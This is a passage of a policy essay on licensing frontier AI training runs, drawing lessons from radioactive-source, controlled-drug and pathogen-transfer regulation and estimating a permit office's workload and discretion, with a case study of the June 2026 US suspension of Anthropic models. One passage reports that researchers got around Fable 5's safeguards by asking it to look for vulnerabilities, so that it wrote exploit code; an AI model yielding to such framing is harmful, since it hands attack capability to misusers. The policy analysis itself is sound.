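Checking a licence with the issuer can also fail, because the issuer may have approved it by mistake. In 2016, the first seller received a genuine licence. If the seller had phoned the regulator, the regulator would have confirmed that the company was entitled to the source, because one of the regulator's own officials had just approved the company. Across the first two tests, the investigators made five applications and got two licences. In 2007 nobody visited the approved company, and in 2016 an official visited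 but didn't press for evidence.

Inventing a convincing applicant would probably be harder for a compute permit than for a radioactive materials licence. An empty office is enough to pose as a small construction firm, but a company that wants 29,000 chips has to name the data centers and find tens of millions of dollars. A permit office would also have a few dozen applications a year to investigate, while the NRC and the states oversee about 21,000 licences. It is more likely that a real company would describe its training run falsely, and the tests provide little evidence about that.

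The second lesson is that a count that starts at a threshold misses smaller purchases that can add up to more than the threshold. Both sellers in 2016 could have followed the rules and still supplied a category 2 amount between them, because nobody adds up category 3 sales. The gap also weakens the stricter check on category 2 orders. The verification system compares the buyer's recorded stock with the buyer's limit, but GAO points out that the record omits any category 3 sources the buyer already has, so the recorded total can be too low.

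A register that adds up compute orders would therefore need reports of orders well below the size that requires a permit. If providers reported every order above 10^25 FLOP, a developer that wanted 10^26 without appearing in the register would need more than ten providers. With reporting from 10^24, it would need more than a hundred. The lower threshold would mean more paperwork about ordinary customers, since about 290 H100-class chips can do 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days at 40% utilization. But the register could simply store each report, with no decision needed until a developer's total reached the size that requires a permit.

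The law also has to define which holdings are counted together. Some oil and gas service companies keep several category 3 sources in one storage area, enough to reach category 1 or 2 in total. Because each source sits in its own locked container, the NRC doesn't treat them as one quantity, and the stricter security rules don't apply. GAO asked the NRC to reconsider this in 2014, and the NRC kept its definition. The export rule of November 2026 has a similar difficulty with "linked data centers", and a permit law would have it with affiliated customers. In each case a company can stay under the threshold by rearranging its property, without owning any less.

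### Where compute differs

The register records the sale of a radioactive source as a single transaction. Once the source ships, the authorities depend on the buyer's reports and on inspections. A compute provider keeps the chips and can continue to measure the customer's use. Compute is also simpler to add up. Officials told GAO in 2016 that they couldn't fully automate licence checks because licences are so complex that a program would struggle to work out how much more a buyer may acquire. A compute permit can state its allowance as one number, and the register can subtract each order from it. However, measurements of compute use are less certain than the known strength of a source.

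Egan and Heim pointed out that a compute provider can cut off a customer at any moment. A seller of radioactive material that discovers a false licence a day after delivery can only call the police. A cloud company that discovers a false permit a day into a hundred-day run can stop the run, and the customer will have had about 1% of the computing it wanted, or roughly 10^24 FLOP. The NRC's rule for when its licence-checking system is down is therefore safer for compute than for radioactive material. If the permit office's system were down, a provider could start a run on the developer's signed statement and shut it off the next day if the office hadn't confirmed the permit.

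That advantage lasts only as long as the training run. Police can look for a stolen source with radiation detectors, as officers in Houston did in 2023 when they found four discarded in a scrapyard. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and no detector will find the copies. A false permit discovered after training ends is worse than a false licence for a source, so follow-up checks need to happen while the chips are still running.

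## Controlled drugs and dangerous pathogens: permission checked order by order

An American pharmacy ordering oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, must send its wholesaler a government form or an electronic order signed with a key that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has certified. A laboratory that wants plague bacteria from another laboratory needs a federal official to approve that specific shipment. Both systems check permission for each transfer, as a compute permit scheme would. The opioid epidemic shows that serious harm can occur even when orders pass these checks.

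### A signature on every order

US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and schedule II is for the most dangerous ones that doctors may still prescribe, such as oxycodone and fentanyl. Every manufacturer, distributor and pharmacy that handles controlled drugs needs a DEA registration. For schedules I and II, the law also forbids supplying anyone without a written order on a form that DEA issues with the buyer's name already on it (DEA, 2025).

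For decades, permission for each order was a paper form in three copies. According to DEA's *Electronic Orders for Controlled Substances* (2005), the buyer kept one copy and sent two to the supplier. The supplier wrote on both what it had shipped, kept one and sent the other to DEA. The buyer then noted on its own copy what had arrived and when. An inspector could compare the three records of a sale, which could expose a pharmacist who was hiding pills.

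The Controlled Substance Ordering System (CSOS) has offered an electronic version since 2005. DEA gives each person who may sign orders a digital certificate, a small file that ties that person's public key to a DEA registration and lists the schedules the buyer may order. DEA signs the certificate, and the buyer signs each order with the matching private key. An order then goes through these steps:

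1. The buyer enters the supplier, the drug, the package size, the number of packages and the date, and signs the order.
2. The supplier's software checks the signature against the text.
3. It checks that the certificate had not expired when the buyer signed.
4. It looks for the certificate on DEA's revocation list.
5. It reads in the certificate whether this buyer may order this kind of drug.
6. The supplier ships to the buyer's registered address, links a record of the quantity and date to the order, and reports the order to DEA within two business days.

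Steps 2 to 5 come from *Requirements for recipients of digitally signed orders* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. *21 C.F.R. Subpart C—Electronic Orders* adds that a supplier may keep a copy of the revocation list until the copy expires, so the supplier can continue to fill orders during an outage at DEA. An order is valid for 60 days, after which the buyer has to sign a new one.

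In the token scheme for compute described earlier, the authority signs its approval of one training run. DEA approves only the buyer, who can then place any number of orders, and no official sees an order before the drugs leave the warehouse. This lets the system handle a large volume of orders, but it can catch few improper ones.

Some smaller rules in the DEA's ordering system for controlled drugs would suit compute unchanged. DEA's *CSOS (Controlled Substances Ordering System) Q&A* explains that neither the buyer nor the supplier may correct a defective order, so the buyer has to issue a new one. If a provider and a developer could correct a permit between themselves, an inspector could hardly tell a correction from a fraud. A supplier may also refuse any order for any reason. A compute law should give providers the same freedom, because they may notice something the permit office missed.

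A certificate expires when the registration behind it does. DEA revokes it earlier if the holder loses the authority to sign, the information it is based on changes, or someone steals the key. No one but the holder may use a certificate, not even a colleague at the same pharmacy, so an investigator looking into a bad order can start with a name.

A thief who can't forge a signature may still enrol under a false name. Applicants used to mail DEA a notarized paper form, but since November 2025 they have had to apply online, where the government's Login.gov service checks photographs of identity documents and a Social Security number. During the rulemaking, one commenter asked for a stricter federal standard for identity checks. DEA replied that the lower standard was sufficient because Login.gov also makes checks like those of financial institutions. That may be reasonable with tens of thousands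 of applicants, but a permit office with a few dozen developers could meet every signatory in person.

The system started slowly. DEA issued the first certificate in August 2005, and a year later the system had reached more than 22,700 certificates and 208,000 transactions, according to Route Fifty's *Substance control* (2006). DEA was still printing about 5.5 million paper forms a year. DEA's *Supporting Statement for Reporting and Recordkeeping for Digital Certificates* reports 31,172 new applications in 2021 and estimates a total of about 93,500 including renewals. Applicants spend about 105 minutes on a new application and 15 minutes on a renewal. Running the certificates costs the government $5.5 to $6 million a year, or roughly $60 per application, with almost half spent on information technology. Signing and checking permits for a few dozen training runs would be a small job by comparison.

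### Approval for one shipment of a pathogen

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white-supremacist connections, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial culture collection after claiming to run a laboratory. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the law calls select agents.

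The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the Federal Select Agent Program for agents that threaten people, and a branch of the Agriculture Department runs it for those that threaten animals and plants. Laboratories must register to keep select agents, and everyone with access needs an FBI records check. To receive a shipment, a registered laboratory must also submit *APHIS/CDC Form 2* and wait for an official to authorize the transfer.

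Under the eCFR text, the authorization is valid for 30 calendar days and becomes void immediately if the facts behind it change, for example if the recipient loses its registration. The recipient must return the completed form within two business days of receiving the package. If the package hasn't arrived 48 hours after the expected time, the recipient must tell the program immediately, so officials hear about a missing package from the party that has no reason to hide it.

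The Federal Select Agent Program approved 231 transfers in 2024, about half the 463 it approved in 2015, according to its annual report. Shelby, Cartagena and colleagues counted 4,402 approvals by CDC alone from March 2003 to December 2013, or about 400 a year. A permit office for training runs above 10^26 FLOP would probably begin with fewer decisions than that, though each would be harder.

Laboratories cancelled 47 of the 231 approved transfers before shipping, about one in five. Developers also change their plans, so a compute register would need a rule that returns an unused allowance after a fixed time. Otherwise approvals nobody intends to use would pile up, and a developer could keep a few in reserve for a run the office might later refuse.

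The 30-day limit on a select agent approval applies to the shipment, not to the research that follows. A compute permit for a hundred-day run could similarly allow 30 days to start the run and set a separate date by which it must end. The clause that voids an approval when the facts change may be even more useful. With such a clause, a compute permit would lapse without anyone having to decide to withdraw it if a foreign investor bought the developer, or if the developer moved the run to a data center that the office had never examined.

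### What the laboratory does with it

The program also has rules for what a laboratory does with the material after an approved transfer. A registration lists the work that the laboratory intends to do, and in 2024 officials approved 551 changes to these work objectives or their attachments, far more than the number of transfers. Certain experiments need separate approval, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. The program received two requests for this separate approval in 2024, both for making versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them.

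A large training run has more in common with these experiments than with the shipment. What worries people is the thing that comes out at the end, and the program does not treat permission to own the ingredients as permission to make it. Nor does it rely on the application alone, since inspectors made 196 visits in 2024 to a population of 230 registered laboratories. (Some of those visits were for new applicants or for changes to a registration.)

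Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. They recovered one of the nine, and the program attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors, such as staff using up a sample without updating the inventory. But these figures come mostly from the laboratories themselves, and because bacteria multiply, a scientist could grow a second culture from an approved one without any vial going missing.

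Someone with every required permission can still be dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, no check on transfers would have stopped him, because he already had access to the anthrax at work.

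### Billions of pills from registered sellers

The drug system has had a far larger failure. Between 2006 and 2012, American companies distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, according to a Washington Post analysis of DEA shipment data, which the paper obtained in 2019 after a court fight. The yearly figure rose from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion. Registered manufacturers sold these pills to registered distributors, which sold them to registered pharmacies, and smuggling played little part. CDC counts nearly 247,000 deaths from overdoses involving prescription opioids between 1999 and 2019.

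Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, supplied many of its own stores from a distribution center in Jupiter, Florida. In 2012, DEA alleged that one store in Fort Myers had increased its oxycodone orders from 95,800 pills in 2009 to 2.2 million in 2011, while the average American pharmacy ordered about 73,000 a year. The store was a registered pharmacy that could lawfully order oxycodone. Steps 2 to 5 of the list above would not have stopped its orders, because none of them involves checking how much the buyer has already bought.

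The signed-order system is only partly to blame. Until October 2014, the most common hydrocodone pills were in schedule III, so pharmacies could order them without the special form or a digital signature. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received almost nine million hydrocodone pills in two years. Oxycodone is the fairest test of the order form because it was in schedule II throughout, and the form did little to slow its growth.

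### The duty to flag a suspicious order

DEA's rules had a second safeguard meant for this problem. Since 1971, they have required every distributor to run a system that identifies suspicious orders and to report those orders to DEA. The rule describes suspicious orders as those that are unusually large, depart substantially from a normal pattern, or are unusually frequent. An order from a store that is buying 23 times as much as it did two years earlier is unusual in both size and pattern.

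Distributors had a strong reason not to look for suspicious orders, since each one was also a sale. McKesson, one of the three largest, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report such orders. According to the Justice Department, its Colorado warehouse then processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs from June 2008 to May 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, all involving one customer that McKesson had recently dropped. In 2017 the company paid $150 million, a record at the time but about seven hours of its revenue, which exceeded $190 billion a year. It also agreed to suspend sales of controlled drugs from warehouses in four states.

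At other firms, the systems worked but staff got around them. Masters Pharmaceutical, a distributor in Ohio, had software that held unusually large orders. Employees often cut these orders to the customer's limit and released them, or deleted them, without telling DEA. A federal appeals court upheld the loss of the company's registration in 2017. The court also confirmed that a distributor must investigate a suspicious order or refuse it, even if it has reported the order. Likewise, a compute provider that spotted an order just over the threshold might quietly suggest that the customer take a little less.

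Large penalties came only after the number of pills had been falling for a decade. McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing, in a settlement with states and local governments that became final in 2022. A training run lasts a few months, so fines that late would have no effect on that run, though they might make providers more careful about the next one.

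The distributors' defence is partly fair. Doctors wrote the prescriptions, and for years much of the medical profession encouraged them to treat pain more aggressively. In 2022 a federal judge in West Virginia ruled for the three companies, finding that they had shipped what pharmacies needed to fill prescriptions, but an appeals court revived the case in 2025. DEA had also approved the growth. It caps how much of each schedule II drug manufacturers may make, and the Justice Department's inspector general found that it raised the cap for oxycodone by about 400% between 2002 and 2013. A distributor could reasonably think the government wanted these pills on the market.

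### Reports that nobody read

DEA had the information to see all this. Manufacturers and distributors report their shipments of the most closely controlled drugs, including oxycodone and hydrocodone, to its ARCOS database, the source of the 76 billion figure. The inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had not used its data systems effectively to detect diversion. Its central file of suspicious orders held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, because the rest sent theirs to local offices. A compute register with perfect records would fail in the same way if the office keeping it had no staff to look for customers whose orders were growing unusually.

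Each distributor saw only its own sales, so a pharmacy that bought a normal amount from each of four wholesalers looked normal to all of them. A customer could split a training run across compute providers in the same way. In 2018 DEA began to let distributors look up how many other suppliers had recently sold a customer the same drug, without naming them. The 2022 settlement goes further and requires an independent clearinghouse that combines the three companies' data. Under a similar arrangement, a compute provider could check how many others were supplying a customer before accepting a large order, without learning their names.

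The suspicious-order duty would also suit compute better than it suited drugs. A distributor can only guess what happens to pills once they reach a pharmacy, whereas a provider can monitor the power draw and network traffic of its own machines, though with the errors described earlier. The law could list the warning signs: a customer that said it was serving users but whose chips behave as if they were training, a string of orders just under the threshold, or a run that continues after its allowance should have run out. On seeing one, the provider would have to stop and ask the customer about it, then report the answer.

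But the provider would still earn money from the order. The 2022 settlement bars the distributors' sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders, and a compute law could put the same restriction on providers' sales staff. At Walgreens the warehouse and the stores had the same owner, as Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind do. Walgreens paid $80 million in 2013 and acknowledged that its reporting of suspicious orders had not met DEA's standards.

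## The regulator's workload and its power over who may train

The DEA collected records of billions of pills but made little use of them. A compute permit office would have far fewer records to review, perhaps a few hundred applications a year, but each one could take weeks of expert work. A late or unfair decision would hold up a training run worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How many applications to expect

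Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various training-compute thresholds. They project the world's total AI compute, assume that 40% of it goes into training released models (30% from 2027), and divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. They ran this calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The median is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, 47 by the end of 2027 and 81 by the end of 2028, or about 23 new models in 2027 and 34 in 2028. For the 2028 total, 90% of the results fall between 45 and 148.

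The count so far is below the forecast. CSIS found three such models in May 2026, while nearly all of the forecast's 1,000 results had at least twelve by the end of that year. The forecast may be too high, but CSIS may also have missed some models. It counted about eighteen above 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the 30 that Epoch AI had already counted in April 2025. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so all these counts depend on outsiders' estimates.

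Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP may add less to the regulator's workload in 2028 than CSIS's counts suggest. Kumar and Manning expect about 48 new models above 10^25 that year, only 40% more than they expect above 10^26. But their data leave out many less prominent models, so the real difference is probably larger.

A permit office would receive more applications than there are released models. A developer may abandon a run with disappointing results and start again with a different design, which would need a new application because the plan has changed. Developers may also train models only for their own use. Kumar and Manning's data include neither case. Developers also keep improving released models with more reinforcement learning. If the law counts compute cumulatively, every round on a model already above 10^26 FLOP is another run above the threshold, unless the law exempts rounds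 below a minimum size. Some developers will also change their plans mid-run and need a permit amendment.

Nobody has measured how often these things happen, so the figures below are guesses meant to show how the work might divide up for each model a developer eventually releases.

| Type of application | Number per released model | Hours of review each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run that produces the model | 1 | 900 | 900 |
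| A run that the developer abandons or keeps in-house | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Further reinforcement learning | 2 | 250 | 500 |
| Amendment | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| All | 6 | 400 on average | 2,400 |

With 34 new models in 2028, the office would receive about 200 applications.

### How many reviewers

The number of reviewers follows from three figures:

reviewers = applications × hours per application ÷ hours a reviewer works in a year

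200 × 400 ÷ 1,600 = 50

A year of 1,600 hours is a full-time job minus holidays, illness and training. Changing the figures changes the answer a great deal:

| Case | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| 200 applications, 400 hours each, 1,600 hours a year | 50 |
| 100 applications instead of 200 | 25 |
| 400 applications instead of 200 | 100 |
| 100 hours each instead of 400 | 13 |
| 1,000 hours each instead of 400 | 125 |
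| 1,200 working hours a year instead of 1,600 | 67 |
| 400 applications, 1,000 hours each, 1,200 hours a year | 333 |

The workload depends most on the hours each application takes, which depend on the purpose of the review. An official could probably check in 100 hours that a safety plan covers everything the law requires. Visiting the data centers, testing their security and going through the test results for the developer's previous model could take 1,000 hours. A legislature that pays for 13 reviewers has therefore chosen the first kind of review, regardless of what the law requires.

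Fifty reviewers would be enough only if every post stayed filled. If ten left and were not replaced, the remaining 40 could decide only 160 of the 200 applications received each year. After one year, 40 applications would be waiting, which means a three-month wait. After two years the wait would be six months, longer than most training runs.

Even without a queue, four people would need about seven weeks to review an application that takes 900 hours, if each spent about 31 hours a week on it.

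### What a month's wait costs

Suppose a developer has rented 30,000 H100-class chips and can't use them for 30 days because its permit is late. At the on-demand price of August 2026, $3.38 an hour, the wait costs:

30,000 × 720 hours × $3.38 ≈ $73 million

Customers who rent on that scale usually negotiate a lower price. At $2 an hour the wait would cost about $43 million, and at $1 it would cost about $22 million. At any hourly price, an idle month adds 30% to the cost of a hundred-day rental.

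A developer can avoid most of this cost by applying before it signs its lease, but not when it needs an amendment, because its chips are already running by then. In the table above, amendments take only 4% of the reviewers' time. The 68 amendments expected in 2028 would need 3,400 hours, or about two full-time reviewers, so an office could cheaply keep a small team that handles only amendments.

Saving money on reviewers generally looks unwise. Figures in GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study of BIS, imply a budget of about $190 million for 585 funded positions in 2024, or $325,000 per position. At that rate, 50 reviewers would cost about $16 million a year, much less than one idle month for a single large run at $2 per chip-hour. But taxpayers pay for the reviewers while the developer pays for the wait, so a finance ministry may see it differently. A fee of about $80,000 per application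 would cover the whole office's budget, but the office would then risk depending for its income on a dozen companies whose applications it must be able to refuse.

### How the export licensing office has coped

BIS is the closest existing comparison, since it already licenses AI chip exports and would be an obvious home for a permit office. According to GAO, it processed 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, 53% more than ten years earlier. The arm that handles licences had 217 positions at the start of that decade and 218 in 2024. Even if all those staff had only reviewed applications, each application would have received about nine hours. If each compute permit took 400 hours to review, 200 permits a year would need 50 people, almost a quarter of that staff.

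GAO also found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016. Officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. GAO found too that BIS's workload figures don't include how long a task takes, so BIS could not supply that number in the staffing formula for its own licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. The bureau points out that this is well under the legal benchmark of 90 days and close to the 2024 average of 60 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Critics compare it with the 2023 average of 38 days. They include Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who blamed the current leadership for slowing licensing "to a trickle" in a July letter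 published by the committee (2026). Both comparisons are correct, but most of the increase since 2023 happened under President Biden.

The average probably leaves out the worst cases, because it doesn't count applications that are still pending. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of the exporters surveyed reported average waits of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with complaints were probably more willing to reply. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found that only 30% of the companies it surveyed thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, against 47% for other export control agencies. This group isn't typical either, because companies that trade with China apply for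 some of the most contested licences. But waits were also long for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan, averaging 76 days in early 2025 according to the chip industry.

Staff losses explain part of the delay. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics, reports that BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19%. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the licensing arm had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. The number of licences processed also fell by about a fifth between 2023 and 2025. That is consistent with a staff shortage, but a person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that companies also submitted 15% fewer applications in 2025. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23% for 2026, mostly for enforcement. Since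 November, BIS has also had to process licences under its remote access rule.

Another cause, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg, is that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, so spending ten minutes on each would take him almost 17 hours. The person familiar with the bureau's operations agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog. A White House spokesman said that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" such decisions were over.

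At 200 applications a year, or about four a week, a political appointee could easily read every compute permit application. That would cause less delay than at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) but give one person much more say over each decision.

BIS denied only 2% of applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85%, according to MarineLink. It presumably returned most of the rest without a decision. For most exporters, then, the burden is the wait, and officials can stop a sale by leaving the application undecided.

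### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

No American law required a licence to release an AI model in June 2026, but the government kept two models off the market for nearly three weeks.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House prepared an order on government testing, and some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump postponed the signing in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

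The executive order President Trump signed on June 2 was voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that agencies would develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developers and the government would choose together. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives August 1 as the deadline for the details.

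Ten days after the signing, on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

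The government's case rests on a warning that Amazon researchers had got around the safeguards of Fable 5, the version for the general public, by asking it to look for software vulnerabilities. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that other companies had also warned the department. Because the model was already in public use, waiting for a hearing would have left the weakness open. The government also had a good reason not to publish a working method of attack, but that doesn't explain why it left the details out of a letter to the company that had to fix the problem.

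Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports the company's claim that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order did little to keep the ability away from hackers, but Anthropic has the most to gain from that claim. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also says government researchers who tested its safeguards found them "extraordinarily strong".

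On June 26 the government let about 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, Anthropic also said it would give the government access to its models before release, share information about misuse and contribute to joint safety research. The June 2 order had invited companies to provide such early access voluntarily.

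OpenAI also changed its plans. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to do so. The broad release followed the administration's approval, which Axios reported on July 8.

### The charge of secret licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner concludes that the voluntary framework has become compulsory in practice. He argues that the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer. He also writes that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and did not publish it. He suggests that under secret rules, a president could give the Republican Party early access to a new model as a trusted partner and leave out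 the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while a competitor that the president's family had invested in released its own. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened.

He also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He is suspicious partly because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Outsiders can't tell whether the June directive was a reasonable response to a security report, a continuation of that fight, or both. Published reasons would have helped them judge, and would also have protected the government if those reasons were good.

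Without a licensing law, officials have already held back two of Anthropic's models, using export powers that leave little room for a court to intervene, and OpenAI limited a launch at their request. A licensing law could improve on this by requiring written reasons and setting time limits. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, which is closer to the suspension-order bills than to a permit.

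A compute permit law goes further than either, because a permit office would decide before there was a model to test. In June the government could point to a specific weakness, and it lifted its order once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

### Newcomers and favourites

Permits would probably favour large developers, though paperwork isn't the main reason. An application that took 2,000 hours at $150 an hour would cost $300,000, less than half a percent of the cost of a $70 million run. That would be about 4% of the cost of a $7 million run using 10^25 FLOP, which a start-up would notice but could probably afford.

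Waiting for a permit is harder for a small company. A developer with as many chips as OpenAI can use 30,000 of them to serve customers until the permit arrives. A start-up that has rented 30,000 chips for one run has no other use for them. It may also find that its investors won't sign until the permit is certain, and that the office won't grant the permit without proof of funding.

Access to officials matters too. Chip companies told Bloomberg that when they complained about delays, Kessler said to call him to have a licence approved. Anthropic settled its dispute with the government in under three weeks, less than a third of the average time for an export licence in 2025. A company unknown in Washington would be unlikely to get the same attention.

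Favouritism would also be difficult to prove. BIS decides so many cases that an auditor could compare thousands of similar ones and see whether the administration's allies wait less. A permit office making 200 decisions a year, most of them for the same dozen developers, would have too few cases for this comparison. If one company waited twice as long as another, the office could always say, perhaps correctly, that the delayed company's training run was riskier.

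The shortage of technical staff makes all of this worse. Someone who can judge a plan for training a frontier model can usually earn several times a government salary working for a developer. The office could borrow experts from developers, but they would be reviewing a former employer or its competitors. A government could reduce this problem by paying well above its normal scale and barring reviewers from joining an applicant for a year or two after they leave, though such a bar also makes recruiting harder.

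### Ways to limit the delay and the discretion

The regulator could cut its work by licensing developers and letting them start runs after giving notice. If fifteen developers each needed 2,000 hours of review a year, and 200 notices took 20 hours each, the total would be 34,000 hours, which would take 21 reviewers instead of 50. Most of the waiting would happen during the yearly licence review, when no chips are idle. The drawbacks are that individual runs go unreviewed and each decision matters more. Wrongly refusing a run permit delays one model, but withholding a licence stops all of a developer's frontier training, which gives officials more power to help or harm that developer.

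The threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. At six applications per model, that is about 90 applications a year, which would require 23 reviewers. Providers need a fixed number to check orders against, so the office would have to publish one, perhaps every three months. A moving threshold also makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how close it is to the frontier. If a 10^26 FLOP model can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so after larger models have appeared.

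Deadlines are the most popular remedy for delays, but the experience of BIS shows that a deadline does little by itself. BIS must decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, yet exporters report waiting much longer. According to Congress.wiki (2026), the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require BIS to send a notice with reasons to any applicant still waiting after 120 days and to publish figures on processing times every quarter. It would also require a GAO audit. As summarized there, the bill does not treat a missed deadline as an approval.

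Automatic approval after a deadline would let training runs go ahead unreviewed when the office is short of staff. In the office with 40 reviewers and 200 applications a year, the queue would reach a 90-day limit after about a year. About 40 runs a year, one in five, would then go ahead without a decision, and a developer with a weak plan could apply when the queue was longest. A compromise is to approve automatically only amendments and further reinforcement learning, for developers whose original run the office has already reviewed. By the guesses above, that would cover four in every six applications and leave reviewers more time for new runs, which matter most. If the office missed the deadline for a new run, its head could instead be required to explain the delay in writing to the legislature.

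Published criteria would help small developers most, because large ones can find out informally what officials want. The cyber test under the June order is classified, and there are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass and an attacker could learn what to look for. But the office could publish its grounds for refusal without revealing the questions. Applicants also need officials who can answer their questions. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before, although *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry overall while it emphasizes enforcement.

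Permit conditions also need a public record, or at least one that other agencies can see, so that no agency can remove a condition without the others being able to find out. The Defense Department showed GAO seven export licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the agencies had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five and said that the conditions were redundant or didn't apply. Defense officials found out only when they looked up the old licences for a new case. For a compute permit, such a condition might be the test result at which the developer has to stop training.

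An appeal has to go to someone who didn't make the original decision, and BIS's rules don't guarantee that. The under secretary settles appeals over licences, so if he also vetoes licences at the start, an exporter appeals to the person who refused it. A permit law could send appeals to a small panel of judges with technical advisers, let the panel see classified evidence, and give it two weeks to decide. A developer with 30,000 chips waiting at $2 an hour each would pay about $20 million over those two weeks.
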